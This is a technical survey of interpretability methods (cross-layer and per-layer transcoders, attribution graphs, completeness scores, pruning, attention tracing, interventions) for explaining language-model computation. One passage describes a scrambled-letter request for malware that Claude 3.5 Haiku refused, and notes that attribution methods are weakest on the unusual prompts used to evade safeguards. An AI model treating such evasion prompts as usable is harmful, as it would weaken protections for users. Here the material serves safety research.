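Language model training data contains many repeated passages. Olah thinks models very likely memorize some of them, in which case a memorization feature is correct. A researcher who finds such a feature in a graph therefore can't tell from the graph alone whether the model or the transcoder memorized the passage.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Olah's example involves a single layer. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) show a different error that can arise when features write to several layers. They built a two-layer model by hand to decide whether $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$ are both true, where each input is +1 or −1.

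The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ equals 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The answer is 1 when the two values in each pair differ, and 0 otherwise. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the first layer gives $e = 1$ and $g = 1$, and the second gives $i = 1$. The model cannot get the answer without the intermediate results.

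The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every layer's output perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps, and the second step read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. The CLT had no active features in the second layer and used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four activated on inputs where one of the pairs had equal values, and cancelled the rest. The CLT's circuit therefore goes from the inputs to the answer in one step.

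An experiment on the model would expose the mistake. If a researcher sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer, the model's final neuron always outputs 0. The CLT's circuit predicts no change, because its answer doesn't depend on those intermediate results.

Lange and colleagues trace this shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which increases when a feature activates but increases little more if that feature writes to additional layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a combined length of $N$. For 16 layers, the lengths are 4 and 16. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so additional outputs increase it even less.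 Some other CLTs keep a fixed number of the most active features, regardless of how many layers each one writes to.

One objection is that a one-step shortcut usually needs many more features than the real computation, so training should favor the real steps. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle, but they still expect some skipping because extra outputs add little to the training penalty. Their toy model can't show how much skipping to expect in a language model, because it has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for the far larger range of inputs that a language model receives.

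### What GPT-2 and Gemma 2 show

If CLTs skip steps in real models, their features should concentrate in early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a matching set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They trained both jointly across layers, so joint training does not explain the difference.

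They then compared attribution graphs on Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT and per-layer transcoders that other groups had released. The prompts were a mix of memorized passages, hand-written examples and random sentences from the internet. They report 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the caption of the resulting plot. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the top answer layer by layer and plotted the running share. The share grew roughly in proportion to depth with the per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all of the positive contribution came from the first two layers.

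The curves are consistent with the shortcut theory, but they would look similar if the CLT were working as intended, because it would attribute to a single early feature what per-layer transcoders spread over many copies. The curves alone can't distinguish this legitimate merging from skipped steps, and the researchers call this evidence indirect.

Their most detailed case concerns the MIT license, a software license found in a huge number of code repositories. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar with a small memorized correction. The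 CLT graph also has a "sell" feature, but its inputs come mostly from features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which looks like pure memorization.

To test whether the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the first group and none of the second. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". It had the same effect on a license the researchers had made up, where the predictions moved toward words such as "publishing" and "printing". They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

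These experiments are good evidence that Gemma-2-2B has a general direction for verb form that the CLT graph misses. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer account is right. Lange and colleagues concede that the model may really use a shallow lookup and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate structure. One reader objected that the case might show only that this CLT missed one feature. The authors replied that the training objective makes such omissions likely and that they were collecting more cases. In the abstract, they describe the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

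### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the trade-off in their own work. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", which their 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph merges them into features at the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph can't show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

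Researchers have good reason to merge repeated features. In many language models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep strengthening it. This strengthening adds copies of the same feature but no new reasoning step. In a per-layer graph, one missing copy can also prevent a researcher from tracing an answer back to its source.

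| Test | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path from input to output, one analogy prompt | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |
| Replacement score, prompt ending "interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Direction of change after a perturbation | broadly similar | broadly similar |
| Size of change after a perturbation | larger error after one layer | smaller error after one layer, but slightly faster growth in the largest models |
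| Two-step Boolean model | one step | both steps |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input through features instead of error nodes. CLT graphs have clearly higher replacement scores and shorter paths than per-layer transcoder graphs, so they leave less unexplained. Neither measure tests whether the steps in a graph match the real model's. The perturbation test does bear on this, and neither kind of transcoder was clearly better on it. A claim about intermediate steps is more convincing when graphs from both kinds of transcoder support it than when only one does. Agreement is not proof, because per-layer transcoders can also learn features that the real model doesn't have, as Olah's example showed.

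Lange and colleagues also suggest testing this more directly by blocking information from passing between two layers of the original model. The behavior should survive if several layers are only strengthening the same feature, but break if a later layer needs an intermediate result from an earlier one.

### The case for trusting the substitute

The main reply is that a transcoder has little room to learn a different algorithm, because it must match the original model at every layer and not only at the end. Olah writes that two sorting algorithms would probably have to be identical if each had to match the other's memory after every step. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that training on a wide range of text limits the problem, but they say that even a CLT with no error on its training data might compute a different function and fail on unusual inputs.

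The Boolean model exposes a gap in this argument for CLTs. The CLT matched the output of both layers without following the model's steps, because it calculated the second layer's output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's results. In the sorting analogy, this is a program that shows the right list after every step but works out each version from the original list. A per-layer transcoder is much less able to do this because it reads the residual stream just before the layer it replaces.

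Another reply came from a commenter on the Boolean model, who said that unfaithfulness mattered to him only when it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. He asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original disagree, such as numbers other than +1 and −1. The authors agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on such inputs, but held that faithfulness requires more than matching behavior. Two programs can both multiply any two numbers correctly yet work differently inside, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication.

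For case studies, the two positions lead to much the same standard. Researchers use graphs to predict what happens when they change a model's internal activations, and such changes put the model in an unfamiliar situation. The Boolean CLT gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs but fails as soon as someone removes the intermediate results. The positions differ only when no available test, on new inputs or on internal activations, could distinguish the two mechanisms.

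### Attempts at a fix

Olah proposed training transcoders to match the original layer's Jacobian, which is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In his absolute-value model, the correct Jacobian for the special list links each output only to its own input, while the memorization feature links all three outputs to all three inputs. A training penalty on the difference between the two tables would therefore discourage the feature. Computing the full tables is expensive, but the penalty equals an average over random vectors:

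$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{T}}\,v\|^2$$

Here $J_{\text{MLP}}$ and $J_{\text{T}}$ are the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, and $v$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term takes little compute because it needs only the effect of a small change in one random direction. With this penalty, the memorization feature disappeared, though some ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

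Olah warns that a transcoder might lower the penalty by using barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian without contributing much to the output. Olah also cautions that a perfect match may be undesirable. If the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that it also uses for other concepts, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for the active concept and nine small, unrelated ones.

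In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in most of the transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, the copies also produced most of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, while the other features matched poorly.

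Those other features also varied from one training run to the next. In a transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, and they made up 14 percent of activations. A case study that relies on the remaining features might therefore show different features in its diagram if the transcoder were retrained. This weakens the assumption that each feature corresponds to a definite unit of the model's computation, though the concepts may still be present in the model, and by Olah's second argument some mismatch in the Jacobian is to be expected.

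Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried replacing transcoders with the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a small linear correction. These models matched the original's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. An error figure such as Haiku's 21.7 percent is therefore hard to interpret alone, because part of what a transcoder gets right or wrong may not affect the model's behavior. In other experiments, they changed the training so that the remaining features became combinations of a few neurons, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

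*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar evidence from a more realistic test model, built so that researchers know its true features. A transcoder reproduced the MLP output with an error of only 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder was clearly better, but it recovered the true features only approximately despite almost perfect reconstruction.

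Few of the proposed remedies have clearly worked on a real language model. Lange and colleagues suggested penalizing a CLT separately for every layer a feature writes to, so that additional outputs would no longer get a smaller penalty. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers and found the penalty harder to tune. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a higher replacement score and got unstable, noisy results.

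*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports more encouraging results on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The study's transcoders represent the difference between this model's MLP layers and those of the model it was built from. The researchers checked internal agreement by replacing only some layers with the substitute and comparing the output probabilities with those of the original reasoning model. When they trained without an additional term called the bridging loss, reconstruction error stayed low, but the outputs of the partly replaced models moved much further from the original's.

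## How much of the computation does the graph leave unexplained?

An attribution graph can be right about every step it contains and still omit much of what produced the answer. Five things drop out between the model's run on a prompt and the published diagram:

- the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct
- the reasons why attention moved information from one position and not another
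- every feature that was not active on the prompt
- the nodes and edges that pruning removes
- the features that researchers leave out of the summary figure because they find them "boring".

Ameisen and colleagues discuss all five losses and describe prompts where one of them hid the whole mechanism. They also use two scores to measure how complete a graph is, but the scores reflect only some of the losses.

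### Where the trail stops

An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It can influence later features and the output, but it has no incoming edges because the method doesn't explain how the model computed the missing part from the prompt. A researcher tracing an answer backward has to stop at an error node.

Sometimes error nodes cover almost the whole prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to anything in the prompt. They were not surprised, because the prompt looks little like the CLT's training text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so the method is weakest on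 some of the inputs that matter most for safety.

The error also varies with depth. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. With ten active features allowed per layer, the CLT left about 5 to 12 percent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Their improved method pools the active features across all layers and assigns more of them to the difficult layers, but it lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. More abstract features also tend to be in the middle layers, so the error may be largest where researchers look for the intermediate steps in a case study.

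Larger transcoders leave less variance unexplained, but each doubling in size helps only modestly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the total number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11 percent, and doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9 percent. If the trend for total features continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. That is a long extrapolation, because they varied the total number of features only fourfold.

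Only part of this error is missing computation. If a transcoder feature writes something that the real layer did not, the error node must contain the opposite to cancel it, so part of an error node may correct the transcoder's own mistakes. Some of the error may also have no effect on the model's behavior, as the neuron-based replacement models of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to how much of an answer it accounts for. That depends on how strongly the error nodes influence the output.

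### Two scores for the gap

Both scores start from the graph's table of edges. Researchers replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide it by the total of all edges into the same node, so that every node's incoming edges add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, each row is a target node and each column a source. The entries of $A$ give influence over one step, those of $A^2$ over two steps, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

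$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the model, so no path can loop.

For the replacement score, researchers add up the influence that the input tokens have on the output. Every path back from the output ends either at a token or at an error node, so the rest of the influence comes from error nodes. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues, who write out both definitions, $t$ is the output and $E$ the set of input tokens:

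$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score looks at each node separately. For every node $v$ that receives input, $f_v$ is the share of that input that does not come directly from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself given a weight of 1:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

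An invented graph has one token, one error node, two features and one output. Feature $f_1$ gets all its input from the token. Feature $f_2$ gets 0.6 of its input from $f_1$ and 0.4 from the error node. The output gets 0.5 from $f_2$, 0.3 from $f_1$ and 0.2 from the error node.

The token reaches the output only through $f_1$, which influences the output directly (0.3) and through $f_2$ (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). The replacement score is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60. The error node contributes the other 0.40, with 0.2 directly and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through $f_2$.

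| Node | Share of input not from error | Influence on the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| $f_2$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Output | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 2.1 | 1.70 |

Completeness is 1.70 / 2.10, or about 0.81, if we count only nodes that receive input. Counting the token as a node with nothing unexplained would raise the score to 0.85, so completeness scores are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

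A graph can have a replacement score of 0.60 and a completeness score of 0.81 because only the replacement score compounds errors along a path. Suppose an answer depends on a single chain of steps, and each step gets 90 percent of its input from the one before and 10 percent from an error node. Completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.9 raised to the number of steps, which gives 0.81 after two steps and 0.53 after six. Completeness therefore measures how well the graph explains a typical important node, while the replacement score measures how much of the answer can be traced back to the prompt.

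### The published values

Ameisen and colleagues report both completeness and replacement scores for the prompt about examiner interviews, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each of these two pairs of figures comes from a single graph, whereas Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts.

| Model and prompts | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
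| 18-layer model, one prompt | per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | four kinds of CLT | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

On the telephone prompt, the two kinds of transcoder explain individual nodes about equally well but differ widely in how much of the answer they trace to the prompt. Path length probably accounts for much of the difference. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length (2.3 and 3.7 steps) gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt, the Copenhagen analogy. The CLT's higher replacement score thus depends partly on its shorter paths, and a CLT that shortened paths by skipping steps the model actually takes would gain the same advantage.

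Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores on random passages, using only 260 prompts because graphs take a lot of compute. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features improved them substantially, but with diminishing returns.

Taken at face value, the Qwen averages mean that about 40 percent of the influence on a typical answer starts in error nodes. The features did not necessarily produce 60 percent of the answer, because the scores use absolute values and so don't distinguish error nodes that push for a result from those that push against it. Suppose one node receives +6 from features and +4 from an error node, and another receives +6 and −4. Both count as 60 percent explained, but removing the error would cut the first node's total input from 10 to 6 and triple the second's from 2 to 6.

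The scores also depend on which units count as explained. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs built from neurons with graphs built from transcoder features on 30 random prompts. If every neuron counts as a node, the replacement score is 1.0, but the graph is unreadable. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not. Allowing more active units also raises a transcoder's score. Zhuo and colleagues found that the CLT with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features (452 per token, against 360 or fewer for the others). A score is hard to interpret unless the number of active features is reported with it.

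A feature also counts as explained in both scores whether or not anyone understands it, so mislabeling one changes neither score. Ameisen and colleagues call the gap between human labels and what features represent another major source of error. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, they found numerous mistakes in their original labels. They had labeled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

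### What pruning and the summary figure remove

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total. It then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, keeping those responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

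To measure the loss, they recalculate the scores with every pruned node counted as error. If pruning removed $f_2$ from the invented graph, for example, the replacement score would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and completeness from 0.81 to 0.46. They published the result for one real prompt, an invented organization's name that the model completes with the acronym "IASG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
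|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Adding nodes improves completeness less and less as the graph grows. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. Pruning therefore discards many nodes that each contribute little, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the main steps. But it makes a weak second mechanism harder to rule out, because pruning first removes paths made of many small contributions.

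The figure most readers see contains less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much less, because the figure leaves out "boring" features on purpose. For example, features that detect a math problem are active on every addition prompt and don't explain why the model answered 95 and not 98, so a score that penalized their absence would be misleading.

The argument is sound for those features, but a reader can't tell from the figure which omissions were of that kind. In the chocolate soup case, a figure that left out the ordinary recipe features as routine cooking knowledge would have hidden the stronger push toward "Chocolate". For later work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest the more principled approach of tracing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features common to all of them. Until then, researchers could apply the pruning calculation to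 the drawing and count everything outside the chosen supernodes as error. This would underrate the drawing, but readers would know how much of the graph it covers.

### What frozen attention hides

Both scores treat attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well and still omit an important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier word lead directly to the answer, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word. It did so because the word followed "Aunt", which researchers already knew from earlier work on much smaller models. For this prompt, then, the newer method explains less than older ones did.

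The loss is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. The researchers asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" contains a feature that responds to text following the marker "(B)" and promotes the token "B", but it doesn't explain how the model picked 1945. Through further work by hand, the researchers found three features that appear to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

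The usual test prompts are unlikely to reveal this weakness. To exclude trivial predictions, Zhuo and colleagues followed Ameisen and colleagues in keeping only prompts whose answer does not appear earlier in the text, which removes every case like "Aunt Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill the gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score before turning the scores into weights. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking, $x_q$, and at the position it looks at, $x_k$:

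$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If researchers write each residual stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error, they can multiply out the expression and get one term for every pair of features. Each term measures how much that pair raised or lowered the head's attention. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such pairs for every two positions, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

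Explaining an edge also requires knowing which attention heads mattered for it. One transcoder feature can influence another several layers later through a huge number of sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next, so that each edge passes through at most one head. But this makes the steps through MLP layers nonlinear, so the graph may be harder to interpret and may hold only very close to the prompt it was made for.

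On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads searched both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on the word "Sally", but only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. When the researchers also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This suggests that when some heads stop attending to the name, later heads normally take over.

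In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question, as they had expected. In both cases the decisive features received input from a similar mix of features on the word "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that freezes attention and adds all heads together would contain the edges from "banana" but not the comparison that decided the answer.

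The explanation of the multiple-choice case is incomplete. The researchers found that the relevant heads attend to features marking a correct answer, and that moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. When they tried to trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from the question. The method also explains a head's attention scores but not its final attention pattern, in which positions compete with each other, so a researcher still has to work out by hand why a head did not attend elsewhere.

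Case studies still do not routinely trace attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants when it builds its graphs, and a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes the method the same way.

### Features that matter because they are silent

A feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges and doesn't appear in the graph. Omitting these features keeps graphs manageable, but they sometimes matter.

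The Michael Jordan prompt is the main counterexample, because in it the features for a familiar name suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answered, or why it made up a fact about somebody else, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive. But the graph omits inactive features, and neither score reflects the omission, because a feature without edges adds nothing to the part counted as unexplained.

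Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Here, they found the right ones by looking at features active on at least one of the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin prompts, and they expect such paired prompts to be important in many future analyses. However, choosing features this way gives up part of the method's main advantage, that a researcher doesn't need a hypothesis before looking at the graph. They also suggest a more automatic search that would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features then become active.

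Paired prompts would probably help with safety questions too, since these often concern something a model failed to do. If a model complies once with a request it normally refuses, the graph for that response contains the features that produced the compliance but not the refusal features that should have been active.

### How small a subgraph can reproduce an answer

If a model needs most of its parts for every answer, a graph with a few dozen nodes can explain little of its computation. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model is needed, using ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and several thousand short Wikipedia passages. It divides each model into its own components, without a transcoder. Each edge is one attention head moving information between two positions, one MLP step or one residual connection. For a 100-token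 input, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges.

For each passage, they started at the final position in the last layer and worked backward, each time adding the available edge that contributed most to the node it feeds. They then set every edge outside the chosen subgraph to zero and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones.

About 0.1 percent of the edges (about 5,000 in the 5-million-edge example) were enough to recover the most likely next token. With about 1 percent (about 50,000), the subgraph reproduced the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. After that, each added edge helped little, and a closer match took about ten times as many edges. The method only approximates the best subgraph, so a better search might find smaller ones.

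These results support the basic idea behind case studies, because a small part of the model accounts for its top answer, but they don't show that this part is the interesting one. The smallest subgraphs consisted mostly of connections in early layers and captured shallow statistics, such as how common a word is. They also varied little between inputs. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most common fifth of the components made up 80 percent of the edges at the 0.1 percent level. Much of what is needed to reproduce an answer may therefore be general machinery, which corresponds to the "boring" features that researchers leave out of their figures.

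This is also a stricter test than the replacement and completeness scores. Those scores divide up influence in a run where every part, including the error, is still present, whereas Kervadec and colleagues removed the rest of the model and checked whether what remained still gave the answer. The closest equivalent for transcoders measures how often the plain replacement model predicts the original model's next token. That test uses all the CLT's active features, so it doesn't show whether the 55 nodes of a pruned graph, or the half-dozen boxes of a published figure, could produce the answer by themselves.

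The share of the model needed to produce an answer also depends on the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues found that predictions required larger subgraphs when the model was less certain and when the next word was rarer. Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98 percent on the Dallas prompt, so this is the kind of prediction a small graph is most likely to capture. A graph of the same size would probably cover less of the computation behind an uncertain answer, even if it looked just as complete.

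## What do intervention experiments confirm?

Interventions act on the original model, so they are the only stage of a case study where the model's behavior can contradict the graph. The chance of a contradiction depends on what researchers change, how much they change it, and which effects they count.

### What each test can show

| Test | What researchers do | What success supports | What it leaves open |
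|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Lower the activation of a supernode, often below zero | The output depends on these features (necessity) | Whether removing them, without pushing further, would be enough |
| Injection | Activate features that were inactive on the prompt | These features can produce the new answer, given the rest of the prompt (sufficiency) | Whether the model ever uses them this way by itself |
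| Swap | Inhibit one supernode and inject its counterpart from another prompt | The two supernodes fill the same role | Which steps come before and after that role |

Measuring the other supernodes after inhibiting one gives evidence about the order of steps. If A comes before B, inhibiting A should weaken B, but inhibiting B should not affect A. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". Inhibiting either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" supernode greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a much smaller effect on the other supernode. This fits the graph, where the two supernodes act in parallel.

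Intervening at different token positions can also show when a step happens. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The other positions serve as a control, showing that the size of the intervention alone cannot explain the result.

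Necessity can be too strict a standard, because a mechanism that works alongside others can matter even if the answer would survive without it.

### Agreement that the method guarantees

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so changing its output can double-count its effect. If researchers add to that output at every layer while the model runs, the addition at layer 2 may already cause the model to produce part of what the feature writes at layer 3, and the excess could grow with each layer.

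Constrained patching, the technique behind Anthropic's published interventions, avoids this in three steps:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and record the MLP outputs.
2. Choose a last layer for the change, the intervention layer. For each layer from the start of the range up to that one, calculate what the MLP output would be if the feature had its new activation, and fix the output at that value.
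3. Let the later layers run normally, with attention patterns still frozen.

Inside the fixed range, the MLPs cannot respond to the change. A feature there still reads the altered residual stream, but the alteration is only the source feature's output multiplied by constants. The graph calculates its direct edges in the same way, so the measured change in the feature's input has to agree with the direct edge.

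Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → X, where A is at layer 1, B at layer 3, C at layer 8, and X is the output token. Researchers inhibit A and choose layer 5 as the intervention layer. B falls by the amount that the edge from A predicts, whatever the original model would have done, so Ameisen and colleagues describe this effect as coming "for free". The experiment can contradict the graph only at C and X, which depend on how the layers after layer 5 react.

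Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why results after the intervention layer can differ from the graph's predictions. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect that the graph predicted correctly, or the original model may lack the graph's multi-step path. In the Dallas study, inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features almost automatically, because the graph has a direct edge between the two, but the model's switch to the capitals of other states was not automatic in this way.

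An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range, which allows knock-on effects. But it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, and the errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking a graph.

Researchers can also derive a prediction from the restriction. In the acronym study's graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through later features, such as "say DAG", at layer 13 and beyond. If that is right, inhibiting "Analytics" should have a steady effect while the intervention layer is below 13, and a shrinking effect as the range extends to the later features and stops them from responding. A decline that started much earlier would have been evidence against the graph.

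### Choices that make a test easier to pass

The strength of an intervention affects what it can prove. A CLT feature's activation is never negative, so setting it to −2 times its normal value puts the model in a state the feature could never produce. This is also three times as large a change as removing the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" leads the next candidate by 5 points and the "Texas" features supply 2 of them. Removing those features leaves a lead of 3, so the model still answers "Austin". Setting them to −2 times their normal activation makes them contribute −4, so the lead becomes −1 and the answer changes. The experiment would then make the features look necessary, even though they supply less than half of the lead.

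Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They often needed negative multiples to change the output meaningfully, and they often injected features at activations well above the usual level. They suspect that the features capture only part of the real mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest working. This is plausible, but removing an irrelevant group of features would also have little effect, and pushing it hard enough might have some. In the acronym study, inhibiting "say _A" at minus one had only a minor effect on the answer, but a larger effect appeared at minus five. The researchers attribute this partly to group size, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six.

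Researchers can also choose the intervention layer. Constrained patching has to stop at some layer, and no single choice captures a feature's whole effect. Anthropic's researchers typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it favors success, because even a group of features with no real role will look more important at its best layer than at an average one.

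They also changed whole supernodes at once and mostly checked the direction of the effects. Such an experiment can confirm that "Digital" promotes "say DA_" without showing that the edge weights are right or that each feature belongs in its group. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse" and say that, ideally, a graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

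Their addition study shows how much a directional check can miss. Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. When they inhibited the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. They advise readers to treat such numerical explanations with skepticism. Both results pass a directional check because the last digit changed and the sum stayed roughly the same size.

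### How well influence predicts effects

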